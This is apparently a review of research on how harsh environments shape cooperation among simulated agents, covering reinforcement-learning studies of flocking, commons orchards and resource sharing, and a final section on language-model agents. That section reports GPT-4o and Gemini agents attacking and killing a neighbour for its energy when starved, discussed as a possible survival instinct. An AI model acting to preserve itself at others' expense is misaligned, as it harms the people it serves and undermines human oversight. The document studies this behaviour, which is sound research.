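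A flock like this could be cooperating, or each member could be hiding behind the others. If a predator catches one animal from a group of five, each animal's risk is 20 per cent, instead of the 100 per cent it would face alone. But the predator still eats one animal, so grouping has only spread the risk. Biologists call such a group a selfish herd. Grouping raises the joint return only if the predator catches fewer animals in total.

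A follow-up by Hahn, Phan and colleagues, *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Swarms*, provides the numbers to check this. They mixed prey that used the learned flocking policy with prey that simply turned away from the predator and ignored everyone else. Caught prey reappeared at once, so the average survival times also give the approximate time between catches, in the last column:

| Fleeing / flocking prey | Survival when fleeing (steps) | Survival when flocking (steps) | Steps between catches |
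|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 10 | – | 517 | 52 |
| 1 / 9 | 415 | 561 | 54 |
| 6 / 4 | 642 | 614 | 63 |
| 7 / 3 | 619 | 610 | 62 |
| 10 / 0 | 183 | – | 18 |

The predator caught prey about three times as often when they all fled as when they all flocked. Flocking therefore reduced the group's overall risk as well as spreading it among the members, so it counts as cooperation by the standard of joint return.

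Yet staying in a full flock is also the selfish choice. A prey that leaves the other nine shortens its own life by 102 steps, while each of the others gains 44, probably because the predator has an easy target in the open. The full flock is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no prey can do better by changing only its own choice. The mixture of seven fleeing and three flocking prey is another equilibrium, and its members live longer.

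The benefit of flocking also depends on space. These results come from an area of 40 × 40 units, the size used in training. In an area of 80 × 80, prey that all fled lived longer than prey that all flocked. Hahn and colleagues suggest that a flock can persist even where everyone would do better apart, because it makes life more dangerous for anyone who leaves. (Caught prey reappeared in the densest part of the flock, which may have affected the exact figures.)

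More recent evidence suggests that some prey gather only because they all run to the same place. In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained prey that lost a point when a predator touched them and received a small penalty for the energy they used. In open space, the prey moved in the same direction with or without predators, but they bunched together only when predators were present.

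To find out why, the researchers placed an imaginary prey at many points on the map and recorded how the trained policy would steer it from each point. The prey headed for the boundary where the two nearest predators were equally far away. If one predator stands at 0 on a line and another at 10, that boundary is at 5, and all prey that run there end up side by side. The nearest predator's position influenced the prey's steering more than anything else the prey observed. So each prey could have been looking for the safest spot without trying to join the others.

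Agents can also gather when there is no danger. In *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging* (2026), agents earned rewards only for finding targets they could not see. They could see which neighbours had recently found one, and this was enough to make them gather. Grouping by itself is therefore weak evidence that agents cooperate under hazard.

### An orchard that can die

Some resources regrow only if enough of the resource is left. Fish need other fish to breed, and a pasture grazed down to bare soil may not recover. When people who share such a resource ruin it because each gains by taking more, economists call it a tragedy of the commons.

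Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, built an orchard of this kind. As in Gathering, agents earn a point per apple and can fire a beam that removes a rival, here for 25 steps. But the chance that a picked apple grows back depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
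|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

If a spot has five apples nearby and agents pick three of them, the average wait for an apple to regrow there rises from 10 steps to 100. If they pick all five, the spot stays empty until the next episode. An agent that leaves an apple to protect regrowth loses a point, while the benefit goes to whoever picks there later.

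A single agent learned to harvest without destroying its orchard, so the task itself was not too hard. Groups went through three phases. At first, the agents wandered at random, picked whatever they came across and left the orchard healthy. After about 900 episodes, they had become so good at finding apples that they stripped the orchard halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random.

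The harvest began to recover after about 1,500 episodes because the agents had learned to shoot each other, not because they had learned restraint. They first did so when apples were very scarce, then in richer and richer conditions. Each hit temporarily removed an agent from the orchard, which gave the apples time to regrow. If every agent spends 25 of every 75 steps out of the game, a group of twelve puts the same pressure on the orchard as a group of eight. The harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents often destroyed the orchard before the episode ended.

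Conflict therefore protected the group from a danger the group itself had created. Someone who measured only attacks would conclude that the agents were getting worse at living together, though the harvest alone might look like evidence that they had learned to cooperate. Perolat and colleagues separately measured the total harvest, how equally it was shared, how late in the episode agents were still picking, and how much time they spent in the game.

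The agents had avoided the collapse of the orchard, but they still faced a social dilemma over fighting. Late in training, an agent earned more by using a policy that fired, whatever the others did, yet the average return was highest when seven agents used policies that did not fire.

Agents that can attack others can also protect a resource by claiming part of it. When only one of twelve agents could fire, it guarded a small territory, harvested it sustainably and earned more than the others, which usually ruined the rest of the map. When all twelve could fire and walls made parts of the map easy to defend, the first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the harvest for a long time, so a group can prevent a collapse and still leave most of its members with little.

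Agents might instead reward or punish each other, giving up some of their own reward to do so. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that this made cooperation rise and fall repeatedly during training, because each agent gains by letting others do the punishing. Cooperation became stable when the researchers encouraged agents that behaved alike to give similar rewards and punishments.

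### Crowded patches and shared pools

In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026), agents harmed each other by crowding together even though they could not destroy the resource. Zhang and Zhao placed 448 cooperators and 192 defectors on a ring of 64 patches. Cooperators produced a resource that everyone consumed. No agent could change type, and each learned only whether to stay or move one patch left or right. Agents lost reward when their patch was crowded.

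When only the cooperators learned, they formed dense clusters where the resource was richest. Someone watching might take this for cooperation, but the number of cooperators had not changed, and the group was worse off than when everyone moved at random:

| | Random movement | Cooperators learn |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit from the resource | 2,998 | 3,066 |
| Loss from crowding | 352 | 858 |
| Total welfare, after production costs | 2,199 | 1,759 |

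Clustering raised the benefit from the resource by about 2 per cent but more than doubled the loss from crowding, so total welfare fell by a fifth. Zhang and Zhao traced the clusters to the agents' tendency to move toward richer patches. When they removed this tendency from a simplified version of the learned policy, the clusters disappeared and welfare returned to about the level seen with random movement. Penalizing each agent during training for the crowding it imposed on others also recovered much of the lost welfare.

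Agents that restock a shared resource face a different problem, because contributing can leave them with too little to contribute again. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) simulates a network in which each individual has a pool that it shares with its neighbours. Cooperators put resources into their own pool and their neighbours' pools. Each pool then grows, up to a limit that depends on how many of its members cooperate, and the simulation divides the contents among them.

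An individual can cooperate only if it has at least one unit for every pool it belongs to. Someone with three neighbours belongs to four pools, so a stock of 3.9 units is too small. Because everyone also uses up resources at each step, a poor individual may never recover, which Oin and colleagues call a poverty trap. Scarcity can therefore stop an individual from cooperating even when cooperation would be its best choice.

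When each pool was split equally, cooperation and resources fell to almost nothing, because defectors received as much as the people who contributed. Sharing in proportion to contributions kept cooperation at about 0.5 but produced great inequality, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65 (0 means everyone has the same amount, and close to 1 means one person has nearly everything). A central planner trained by reinforcement learning raised cooperation to nearly 1, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

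The planner's policy suggested that a good rule treats members differently according to how many connections they have. Such a rule protects members with few connections from the poverty trap, rewards those with a moderate number for contributing, and moves resources away from the best-connected. However, only the planner learned from rewards. The individuals changed strategy by a fixed rule based on payoffs, so the study is better evidence about how to divide a resource than about what independent learners would do with it.

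### When a collapse is hard to reverse

In the orchard, every episode begins with a fresh supply of apples. *Supplementary Information for Collective Cooperative Intelligence* (Barfuss et al., 2024) describes a model in which a collapse can last much longer. The environment is either prosperous or degraded. While it is prosperous, two agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 1, S = −2, T = 3 and P = 0. At each step, the chance of collapse is zero if both cooperate, 10 per cent if one defects and 20 per cent if both do. After a collapse, each agent loses 5 per step whatever it does, and the environment has a 1 per cent chance of recovering at each step.

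Whether cooperation can last depends on how bad the collapse is and how much the agents care about the future. Suppose that both cooperate and one considers defecting for a single step. It has a 90 per cent chance of getting 3 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 5, which averages 2.2. This is 1.2 more than it gets by cooperating. In return, it accepts a 10 per cent chance of losing the difference in future value between the two states. With a discount factor γ, that difference is

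6 / (1 − 0.99γ),

because a degraded step is 6 units worse than a prosperous one, and the degraded state has a 99 per cent chance of continuing at each step. Cooperation is stable if

0.1 × γ × 6 / (1 − 0.99γ) > 1.2,

which is true when γ is above about 0.67. The same method shows when an agent would give up defecting even though its partner still defects. Repeating the calculation for milder and more severe collapses gives these thresholds:

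| Loss per step after a collapse | Mutual cooperation is stable if γ is above | Mutual defection is unstable if γ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | never |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.56 |

A more severe collapse makes cooperation possible among agents that give less weight to future rewards. With a loss of 5, agents settle on defection when γ is below 0.67 and on cooperation when it is above 0.91. In between, both outcomes are stable, so the result depends on how the agents behave at the start of training.

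The agents' behavior therefore depends on past conditions as well as current ones, an effect called hysteresis. If γ slowly falls from 0.95, agents that already cooperate can continue until it reaches 0.67. Once they have switched to defection, γ has to rise above 0.91 before they cooperate again. Barfuss and colleagues use the model to illustrate both hysteresis and such abrupt changes. Hysteresis also occurs when the collapse becomes more severe. If γ is 0.8, agents trained with a loss of 1 per step settle on defection and keep defecting when the loss rises to 5, whereas agents that start with a loss of 5 may learn to cooperate. An experimenter who raises the severity gradually could therefore find less cooperation than one who begins with a severe collapse, even if the final settings are identical.

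### How danger shortens the horizon

A risk of death makes future rewards count for less. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 5 per cent chance of dying at every step has an effective discount factor of 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405. A simple measure of the agent's horizon is the sum of the weights of all future steps, 1 / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The risk of death reduces this horizon from 100 steps to about 17.

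A shorter horizon weakens threats. Suppose that two agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, P = 2.9, T = 5 and S = 0, and each will stop cooperating for good if the other defects. An agent that defects gains 2 at once and loses 0.1 at every later step. The threat deters defection only if the effective discount factor is above

(T − R) / (T − P) = 2 / 2.1 ≈ 0.952.

Without the danger, continued cooperation is worth 300 and defection about 292, so the agents cooperate. With a 5 per cent risk of death per step, cooperation is worth 50.4 and defection 50.8, so the threat no longer deters defection.

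These payoffs make cooperation unusually fragile because mutual defection is almost as good as mutual cooperation. With the more typical payoffs R = 3, P = 1 and T = 4, the threshold is only one third, and the risk of death would have to exceed 66 per cent per step to remove the threat. A shorter horizon matters most when cooperation brings a small benefit over a long time. A shorter horizon could also discourage conflict, since agents in Gathering attacked less when they gave less weight to the future.

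The argument changes if cooperation itself makes the agents safer. Suppose that a shared danger kills both agents with a chance of 5 per cent per step if both defect, 3 per cent if one defects and 1 per cent if both cooperate. With the fragile payoffs above, always following each policy gives an agent these total values:

| | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 151 | 0 |
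| Agent defects | 126 | 49 |

Defecting still earns more per step, but it shortens the agent's life. This turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, where cooperating is the better choice if the partner is at least two-thirds likely to cooperate. The agents don't need to threaten each other to sustain cooperation. This is the common-enemy effect again, with survival as the shared benefit.

Dangers that the agents cannot reduce weaken this effect. With an extra 2 per cent risk of death per step, an agent gets 76 by cooperating with a partner who always cooperates and 85 by exploiting that partner. The agents can still sustain cooperation by threatening to stop cooperating if the other defects, because a defector would then get only 40. With an extra risk of 30 per cent per step, this threat is no longer enough to sustain cooperation.

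*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies. In its model, the risk of extinction makes people impatient, and having children and caring about their future doesn't remove that impatience. A higher risk makes long-term investments less attractive, including investments in reducing the risk itself. The paper therefore recommends binding agreements and institutions that take a longer view. For learning agents, the calculation above suggests that adding a danger they can fight may encourage cooperation, while adding one they can't fight may make them less willing to protect themselves from any danger.

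## Variance: when sharing protects agents from bad luck

An agent with enough food on average can still starve in a bad week, which is why the valley farmers described earlier gain by lending each other grain. Standard learning agents won't discover this benefit, because a steadier supply is worth nothing to them.

### Why a standard learner ignores variance

A standard reinforcement learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return, so it values a policy that brings in 4 apples every day the same as one that brings in 8 on half of all days and none on the rest. Economists call such a decision-maker risk-neutral.

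Suppose two agents each find either 10 units of food or nothing, with equal chance and independently of each other, and earn a reward of 1 per unit. Alone, each earns 5 on average, with a variance of 25. If they always split what they find equally, each earns 10, 5 or 0 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The average is still 5, but the variance halves to 12.5.

An agent that has just found 10 units has even less reason to share, because it would lose 5 by splitting them. A partner's threat to stop sharing with anyone who refuses would not change this, however much the agent cares about the future, because a future with sharing is worth no more to it than a future without.

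This changes if extra food brings diminishing returns. Suppose the reward is the square root of the food eaten, so that the tenth unit adds much less than the first. A lone agent then averages 1.58 per step and a sharing agent 1.91. Splitting a lucky find still lowers the finder's reward at that step from 3.16 to 2.24, but continued sharing now raises its average reward in later steps. If each agent stops sharing for good once the other refuses, splitting gives a higher total discounted reward than refusing when the discount factor is above about 0.74.

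A designer can also build risk aversion into the objective, for example by scoring a policy as its average reward minus half the standard deviation. If each unit again gives a reward of 1, a lone agent scores 2.5 and one that shares scores about 3.2.

### When each agent needs a minimum

A survival threshold can make variance matter too, and it can make sharing either help or hurt. In this illustration, each of two agents needs 4 units to survive and has an even chance of finding food. The table gives each agent's chance of survival when the lucky outcome is 10, 6 or 3 units:

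| Food when lucky | Average supply | Alone | Equal split | Giving only what is spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sharing helps under moderate harshness but hurts under severe harshness. When the lucky outcome is 10, one find feeds both agents, and they die only if both are unlucky. When it is 6, an equal split of one find leaves each agent with only 3 units, so both die unless both are lucky. If only one is lucky, it could have survived by keeping all 6 units.

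Pooling pulls each agent's supply toward the average, which helps if the average is above what the agent needs and hurts if it is below. When the average is too small to live on, an agent can survive only if luck gives it more than the average, so variance can be useful in a poor environment even though it can be harmful in a rich one.

The last column shows a more careful rule, under which a lucky agent keeps the 4 units it needs and shares only the rest. This rule never lowers an agent's chance of survival. With two agents and a lucky outcome of 6, it doesn't raise that chance either, because the 2 spare units can't feed the partner. With three agents, two lucky ones can together save an unlucky one, which raises each agent's chance of survival to 0.625.

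A threshold can give even a risk-neutral learner a reason to share if starving ends its rewards. Suppose the lucky outcome is 10, the reward is again 1 per unit, and an agent has just found food while its partner has found none. If it keeps everything, its partner dies, and it can expect 10 units now and 10 more over the rest of its life. If it splits the food and both go on sharing, it gets 5 now and can expect 20 later. Sharing is better if the discount factor is above about 0.88. If the designer returned starved agents to the game immediately, this reason would disappear.

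### From adversity to uncertainty

Andras and colleagues argue that harsh environments favour cooperation because they make an individual's food supply more uncertain, since animals there pass over food that isn't worth the effort. They cite field studies of rodents that choose more profitable food on moonlit nights and in open habitat, where predators are more dangerous.

Their proof requires that more than half of the animal's finds stay worth taking. Suppose m is the smallest amount the animal accepts, and rejected food counts as zero. Raising m then increases the variance of the supply as long as m is less than twice the average supply. This condition holds when more than half of the finds are larger than m, because the average must then be more than half of m.

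Beyond that point the effect can reverse. In the opening section's example with items of 1, 2, 3 and 4 units, rejecting the smallest item raised the variance to 2.19, and rejecting the 2-unit item as well raises it to 3.19. But the variance falls to 3 when only the largest item is worth taking, and to 0 when no item is, because the agent then always gets nothing.

In simulations by Andras and colleagues, cooperation settled at a higher level where uncertainty was greater. They simulated 20 populations at each of three levels of uncertainty. Each population began with about 1,500 agents and ran for 1,000 time units, or roughly 17 average lifetimes. Every agent had an inherited probability of cooperating, and these probabilities were initially spread evenly between 0 and 1. At each step, an agent played a Prisoner's Dilemma with one of its ten nearest neighbours. Agents died if they had too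 few resources to live on, and those with more resources left more offspring.

Andras and colleagues assume that two agents who pool their resources usually produce more than they would separately, and that cooperators divide this gain. Each agent's new resources then come from a normal distribution whose average depends on the game and whose spread is the same for everyone. As described, cooperation raises an agent's average but doesn't reduce the spread, so it works differently from equal sharing, even though the researchers compare it to joining an insurance scheme.

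A higher average can still protect agents, especially when luck varies widely. Suppose an agent needs 5 units to survive, and two competitors average 10 each while two cooperators average 12 each. With a standard deviation of 2, both types fall short less than 1 per cent of the time. With a standard deviation of 5, competitors fall short about 16 per cent of the time and cooperators about 8 per cent.

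This shows why pairs of cooperators do well in an uncertain world, but not why cheats fail to replace them. A competitor that exploits a cooperator might average 14, in which case only about 4 per cent would fall short. Andras and colleagues say they have no analytical explanation for their result, but they mention that offspring start life close together, so cooperators often meet relatives that also cooperate.

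Their result also covers only surviving populations, which could exaggerate it. In a group of 20 populations, ten might have 30 per cent cooperation and ten 50 per cent. If hardship wiped out eight of the less cooperative ones, the average would rise from 40 to about 47 per cent without any population becoming more cooperative. The researchers' explanation, that populations last in uncertain places only if they cooperate enough, is consistent with this kind of filtering.

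The weakest part of the argument, however, is the connection between the proof and the simulation. Rejecting more food raises the variance and lowers the average, but the simulation raises only the variance. In the earlier illustration, equal sharing became harmful because the average fell. So although the simulation is reasonable evidence that variance can favour cooperation under selection, it is poor evidence that adversity does.

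### Farming households and the rain

A simulation of early farmers produced the opposite pattern. Gower-Winter and Nitschke (2022), in *Do Harsher Environments cause Selfish or Altruistic Behavior?*, placed 100 households in four settlements on a 100 × 100 grid. Rainfall rose and fell at a low, medium or high frequency. They combined the three rainfall frequencies with four initial mixtures of generous and selfish households and ran each of the 12 resulting scenarios 50 times.

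Households learned from experience whether to forage or farm. Their willingness to share changed through inheritance, mutation and the influence of their settlement rather than through rewards. Each household had one probability of granting a request from a peer and another of granting a request from a household of lower status. Status meant current resources plus recent gifts.

Willingness to give to poorer households fell as stress became more frequent. Willingness to give to peers barely changed, probably because peers seldom asked. Requests from poorer households rose sharply during each wave of stress, so a rich household that often said yes could lose much of its wealth. Some rich households gave away so much that they then had to ask their peers for help.

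Complete selfishness also did badly. When stress occurred at low or medium frequency, mostly generous populations became more selfish and mostly selfish ones became more generous. Gower-Winter and Nitschke suggest that some intermediate level of giving works best, but they call their results preliminary.

The contrast with Andras and colleagues makes sense because each agent in the 2007 simulation had its own luck, while a failure of the rains hits every household at once, so hardly anyone has food to spare when requests arrive. The household study also varied how often hard times came rather than variance in the strict sense, since more frequent waves do not mean larger swings.

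Even so, this result is hard to reconcile with *Extreme Environments Perpetuate Cooperation*, which simulated farming societies and found that altruistic trading did better under frequent stress. Such results seem to depend heavily on how a model defines generosity and which agents may ask for help.

### Keeping what is needed and giving the rest

*Emergence and Evolution of Cooperation Under Resource Pressure* (Pereda, Zurro and colleagues, 2017) models hunter-gatherers and is the closest match to the two-agent illustration. Each of 300 individuals has some chance of finding one unit of food per period. An individual that finds food gives a fixed proportion of it to one that found none. An individual's success is the number of periods in which it gets more than the minimum everyone needs. Every ten periods, individuals copy the most successful strategy in a small sample of the population.

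Pereda and colleagues varied the chance of finding food and the minimum from 0.2 to 0.8, with 30 runs for each of the 49 combinations. Three patterns emerged:

- Where food was easy to find and the minimum was low, nearly every strategy succeeded, so generosity drifted without direction.
- Under moderate stress, individuals kept what they needed and gave away the rest, preferably to others who were generous.
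- Where food was hard to find and the minimum was high, giving was mostly low and no strategy lasted.

The middle pattern depends on surplus food having no other use. Agents in the model can't store food and gain nothing from eating more than the minimum, so giving away the surplus doesn't hurt them. The norm would be harder to sustain among agents that earned a reward for every unit they ate.

Arithmetic explains part of the change under severe stress. If the minimum is 0.4 of a unit, a lucky individual can feed itself and one other. If it is 0.7, only 0.3 is spare, and an unlucky individual would need gifts from three donors in a population where few have anything to give. (Starvation doesn't kill anyone in this model, so it can't show what happens once hardship thins out the population.)

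Maasai herders in East Africa follow a similar rule. In a partnership called *osotua*, which means "umbilical cord", a herder asks for livestock only when in need, and the partner gives if it doesn't endanger their own herd. The gift creates no debt. *Cooperation in an Uncertain World* (Aktipis, de Aguiar and colleagues, 2016) compared this with *esile*, a system of loans that herders must repay.

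One simulation modelled pairs of households that each began with 70 animals and needed at least 64. Herds grew by an average of 3.4 per cent a year, with occasional losses from drought or disease. At that average rate, a household on its own would take eight years to reach about 92 animals, enough to still have 64 after a 30 per cent loss. If two households with equal herds support each other and only one suffers the loss, each needs about 76 animals, which takes three years.

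Pairs that gave according to need kept their herds longer than pairs that tracked debts, and both did better than pairs that exchanged nothing. Debts can prevent further sharing because a herder who has two bad years in a row may be unable to repay the first year's loan by the second. The need-based rule also requires no record of past gifts.

The sharing rule's advantage over lending was greatest when losses took 20 to 30 per cent of a herd and came in 5 to 10 per cent of years. All herds survived under either rule when losses were very small or rare, and all died when losses were very large or frequent. The benefit of a good sharing rule therefore rises and then falls as harshness increases, as does help between plants in some field studies.

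All of these herders followed fixed rules, so the model shows which rules work but not whether agents would learn them. Aktipis and colleagues compare the choice between lending and giving according to need to a Stag Hunt. Either system is stable once everyone follows it, but a pair that gives according to need survives longer. Learners that began with lending might therefore never switch.

### When everyone has a bad year

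Sharing can protect agents only if some of them have food when others don't. In the two-agent illustration with a lucky outcome of 10, sharing raises each agent's chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.75 when their luck is independent. The chance with sharing falls to 0.6 if their luck has a correlation of 0.6, and to 0.5, the same as living alone, if they are always lucky or unlucky together.

Campennì, Cronk and Aktipis (2021), in *Need-Based Transfers Enhance Resilience to Shocks*, tested this in networks of 30 to 100 households. The probability that a loss would hit every household at once ranged from 0 to 1, and they ran each combination of settings 10,000 times. Households survived longer when their losses were less correlated and when they belonged to larger networks.

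Herders seem to understand the problem. Campennì and colleagues report that people often look for partners in other ecological zones, since the highlands have more water but also more disease than the dry lowlands. Even this failed during the *Emutai* ("wiping out"), 19 years around 1900 when drought and epidemics struck people and livestock across the region. Social relations broke down, and sections of the Maasai fought a civil war.

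An experimenter studying variance therefore has to decide whether supply varies between agents or over time. If half of the apple trees in a simulated orchard fail at random each season, agents with different trees can help each other. If all the trees fail together every second season, the average supply and each agent's variance are the same, but agents have nothing to share in a bad season, so only stored food would help.

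### What trained agents do about accidents

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested whether reinforcement learners would rescue each other from bad luck. Two agents moved around a field where they could pick up food, eat it or pass it to each other. While both could move, each had a 0.05 per cent chance per step of an accident that used up most of its energy and left it unable to move. Without food from its partner, it would die about 300 steps later, ending the episode for both.

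The agents didn't learn to rescue each other, even though either could be the next victim and both might have benefited. Letting each agent observe its partner's energy didn't help. Agents learned to fetch food for an injured partner only when the researchers counted the partner's hunger as part of the agent's own, at half weight.

The reward may explain why. An agent earned reward when its hunger fell and lost reward when it rose. Over a lifetime these gains and losses largely cancelled out, leaving the difference between its hunger at the start and at the end. A long life therefore earned little more than a short one, so an agent lost little reward by starving.

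Accidents were also too rare to matter to such a learner. Yoshida and Man used a discount factor of 0.99, which gives the agent a horizon of about 100 steps, and its chance of an accident within that time is about 5 per cent. More frequent accidents or a longer horizon would make a fairer test of whether agents can learn to insure each other.

Counting a partner's hunger as one's own doesn't guarantee help either. In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) built a similar agent by hand, without training, and varied the weight on the partner's need and the amount of food needed to survive. When that amount was low, the agent carried food to its partner at every weight from 0.25 to 1. When it was medium or high, the agent never did so at any weight tested. This world had no random luck, but the result fits the severe end of the earlier illustration, where giving weight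 to a partner's need can't make up for a lack of spare food.

### Agents that dislike risk

Joining a sharing partnership reduces a herder's risk from drought but adds the risk that the partner will be unreliable. In the simulations by Aktipis and colleagues, neither form of exchange consistently did better than no exchange unless partners gave at least 80 per cent of the time when they should. Risk aversion might therefore lead a learner both to value sharing and to distrust its partner.

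Recent research on risk-averse learners deals mostly with the second kind of risk. Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, show that disliking variable rewards makes cooperation harder in a Stag Hunt. In their main example, hunting hare always earns 2, while hunting stag earns 5 with a cooperative partner and −5 without one. A risk-neutral agent hunts stag if its partner is at least 70 per cent likely to do so. For an agent that subtracts a fifth of the standard deviation from its expected reward, the threshold rises to about 78 per cent.

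The paper's training experiments are weaker evidence than its calculation because they are harder to interpret. The agents it calls risk-averse settled on hunting hares, but it labels the same setting risk-averse in its theory and risk-seeking in its experiments.

Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, found that caution can have the opposite effect. Their agents prepare for partners who behave somewhat worse than expected. The more risk-averse an agent is, the larger the lapses it takes into account. In one example, two robots push an object toward a target 1 unit away, and each loses reward for its own effort. With one setting for the randomness in their behaviour, each robot's average push is

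1 / (3 − τ/2),

where τ is its risk aversion. Risk-neutral robots push 0.33 each and leave the object well short. At τ = 1 they push 0.4 each, which is the best effort for the pair. Beyond that they push too hard for their own good.

Qu and colleagues also proved that enough risk aversion removes free-riding in a class of two-player games with a shared reward. An agent that leaves all the work to its partner loses the most if the partner stops, so a risk-averse agent does some of the work itself. In their training experiments, risk-averse agents also worked better with unfamiliar partners.

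*Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) describes a small grid world with a similar result. It has the payoffs of Chicken, where an agent earns 2 if both cooperate, 3 if it defects against a cooperator, 0.5 if it cooperates with a defector and 0 if both defect. An agent that expects the worst of its partner cooperates, because against a defector it earns 0.5 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. When both agents reason this way, each earns 2.

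The results are consistent once we account for how a partner's failure changes the value of an agent's own effort. In Chicken and the robots' task, an agent's effort matters more when its partner does less, whereas in the Stag Hunt it is wasted if the partner fails. The food store described earlier is a game of Chicken in mild conditions and a Stag Hunt when the raiders are stronger. Caution about partners would therefore encourage agents to defend the store in mild conditions and stay at home in harsh ones.

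## Language-model agents under survival pressure

A language-model agent enters a simulated world with most of its behaviour already in place, because developers have trained the model on a huge amount of text and then adjusted it to follow instructions. The experimenter describes the agent's situation in words, including its energy, neighbours and available actions, and the model replies with an action. In the experiments below, events in the simulation do not change the model.

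The trained agents in Gathering attacked because earlier attacks had brought them more apples. A language-model agent that attacks on its first turn has no such experience. It relies on what the model learned from text during pretraining and on its prompt, the written description and instructions it receives. These experiments therefore show how pretraining and instructions affect an agent's behavior under hardship, rather than how agents learn from hardship. An agent can still adjust during a game if the experimenter lets it read a record of earlier turns, but the adjustment lasts only while the agent has that record.

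### Two agents and no food

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) built a world modelled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which agents gather food on a grid. Moving took 2 units of energy, staying put took 1, and each food source supplied 50. Agents died when they ran out of energy. They could send messages, reproduce, give energy to a neighbour, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt contained these rules but no goal, not even survival.

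In groups of up to 60 with food available, GPT-4o agents shared often and occasionally attacked, while GPT-4.1-mini agents reproduced often and shared little.

The researchers then placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. They ran this trial with the standard prompt and with one extra sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. The paper reports percentages, such as attacks in 83.3 per cent of trials for GPT-4o. These percentages and their standard deviations fit six trials per model and prompt, so the results out of six are:

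| Model | Attacked, standard prompt | Attacked, game prompt | Shared, standard prompt | Shared, game prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The paper's text contradicts its table about which prompt stopped Gemini 2.5 Flash from attacking. These are the table's figures.)

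All eight models faced the same shortage, but five never attacked and Claude 3.5 Haiku nearly always shared. The choice of model can therefore determine whether scarcity appears to cause conflict. The effect of the extra sentence is less certain, because a gap as large as GPT-4o's would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time even if the sentence made no difference.

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks may reflect a genuine survival instinct, since the attacks mostly stopped when the prompt described a game. But a model without such an instinct could show the same change by imitating how people write about starvation and how they write about games.

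The two agents in the trial also had no way to increase their combined lifespan. If both stand still, each lives for about 20 steps, for a total of about 40. If one kills the other at the start and takes its energy, the survivor lives for about 40 steps. Sharing only moves energy from one agent to the other. The trial therefore shows which models attack when attacking is the only way to live longer, but not whether scarcity turns agents away from useful cooperation. It also used only one level of food, so there is no milder condition for comparison.

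Some agents followed instructions despite the danger of death. In another test, a lone agent had instructions to fetch treasure from beyond a lethal patch of poison. Agents running GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time, while those running GPT-4o obeyed in a third of trials.

### Counting trades or measuring their rate

Experiments that increase harshness in steps can show more about its effects. Pasichnyk did this in the simulation described earlier by raising upkeep, the amount of food each agent had to use up per turn. All 16 agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

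Completed trades were most numerous at an upkeep of 5. Pasichnyk compares this to the Yerkes–Dodson law in psychology, under which moderate stress produces the best performance and both boredom and panic make it worse. The table adds the number of trades per turn to the published results:

| Upkeep | Completed trades | Turns played | Trades per turn | Share of actions that were attempts to trade |
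|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 60 | 0.18 | 2.8% |
| 2 (second run) | 12 | 60 | 0.20 | 4.4% |
| 4 | 12 | 60 | 0.20 | 3.9% |
| 5 | 29 | 60 | 0.48 | 8.4% |
| 6 | 16 | 58 | 0.28 | 6.5% |
| 7 | 8 | 20 | 0.40 | 9.5% |

The number of completed trades fell at the harsh end mainly because the harshest game ended early. As a share of all actions, completed trades rose from 1.7 per cent in the mildest game, with an upkeep of 2 (11 of 648), to 4.0 per cent in the harshest, with an upkeep of 7 (8 of 201).

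Agents in the harsh game also tried to trade about three times as often, as a share of their actions. The percentages work out to about 18 attempts in the mild game and 19 in the harsh one, which had less than a third as many actions. About 60 per cent of attempts succeeded in the mild game and about 40 per cent in the harsh one, perhaps because fewer agents had anything to spare. Attacks fell only from 11.7 per cent of actions in the mild game to 9.5 per cent in the harsh one.

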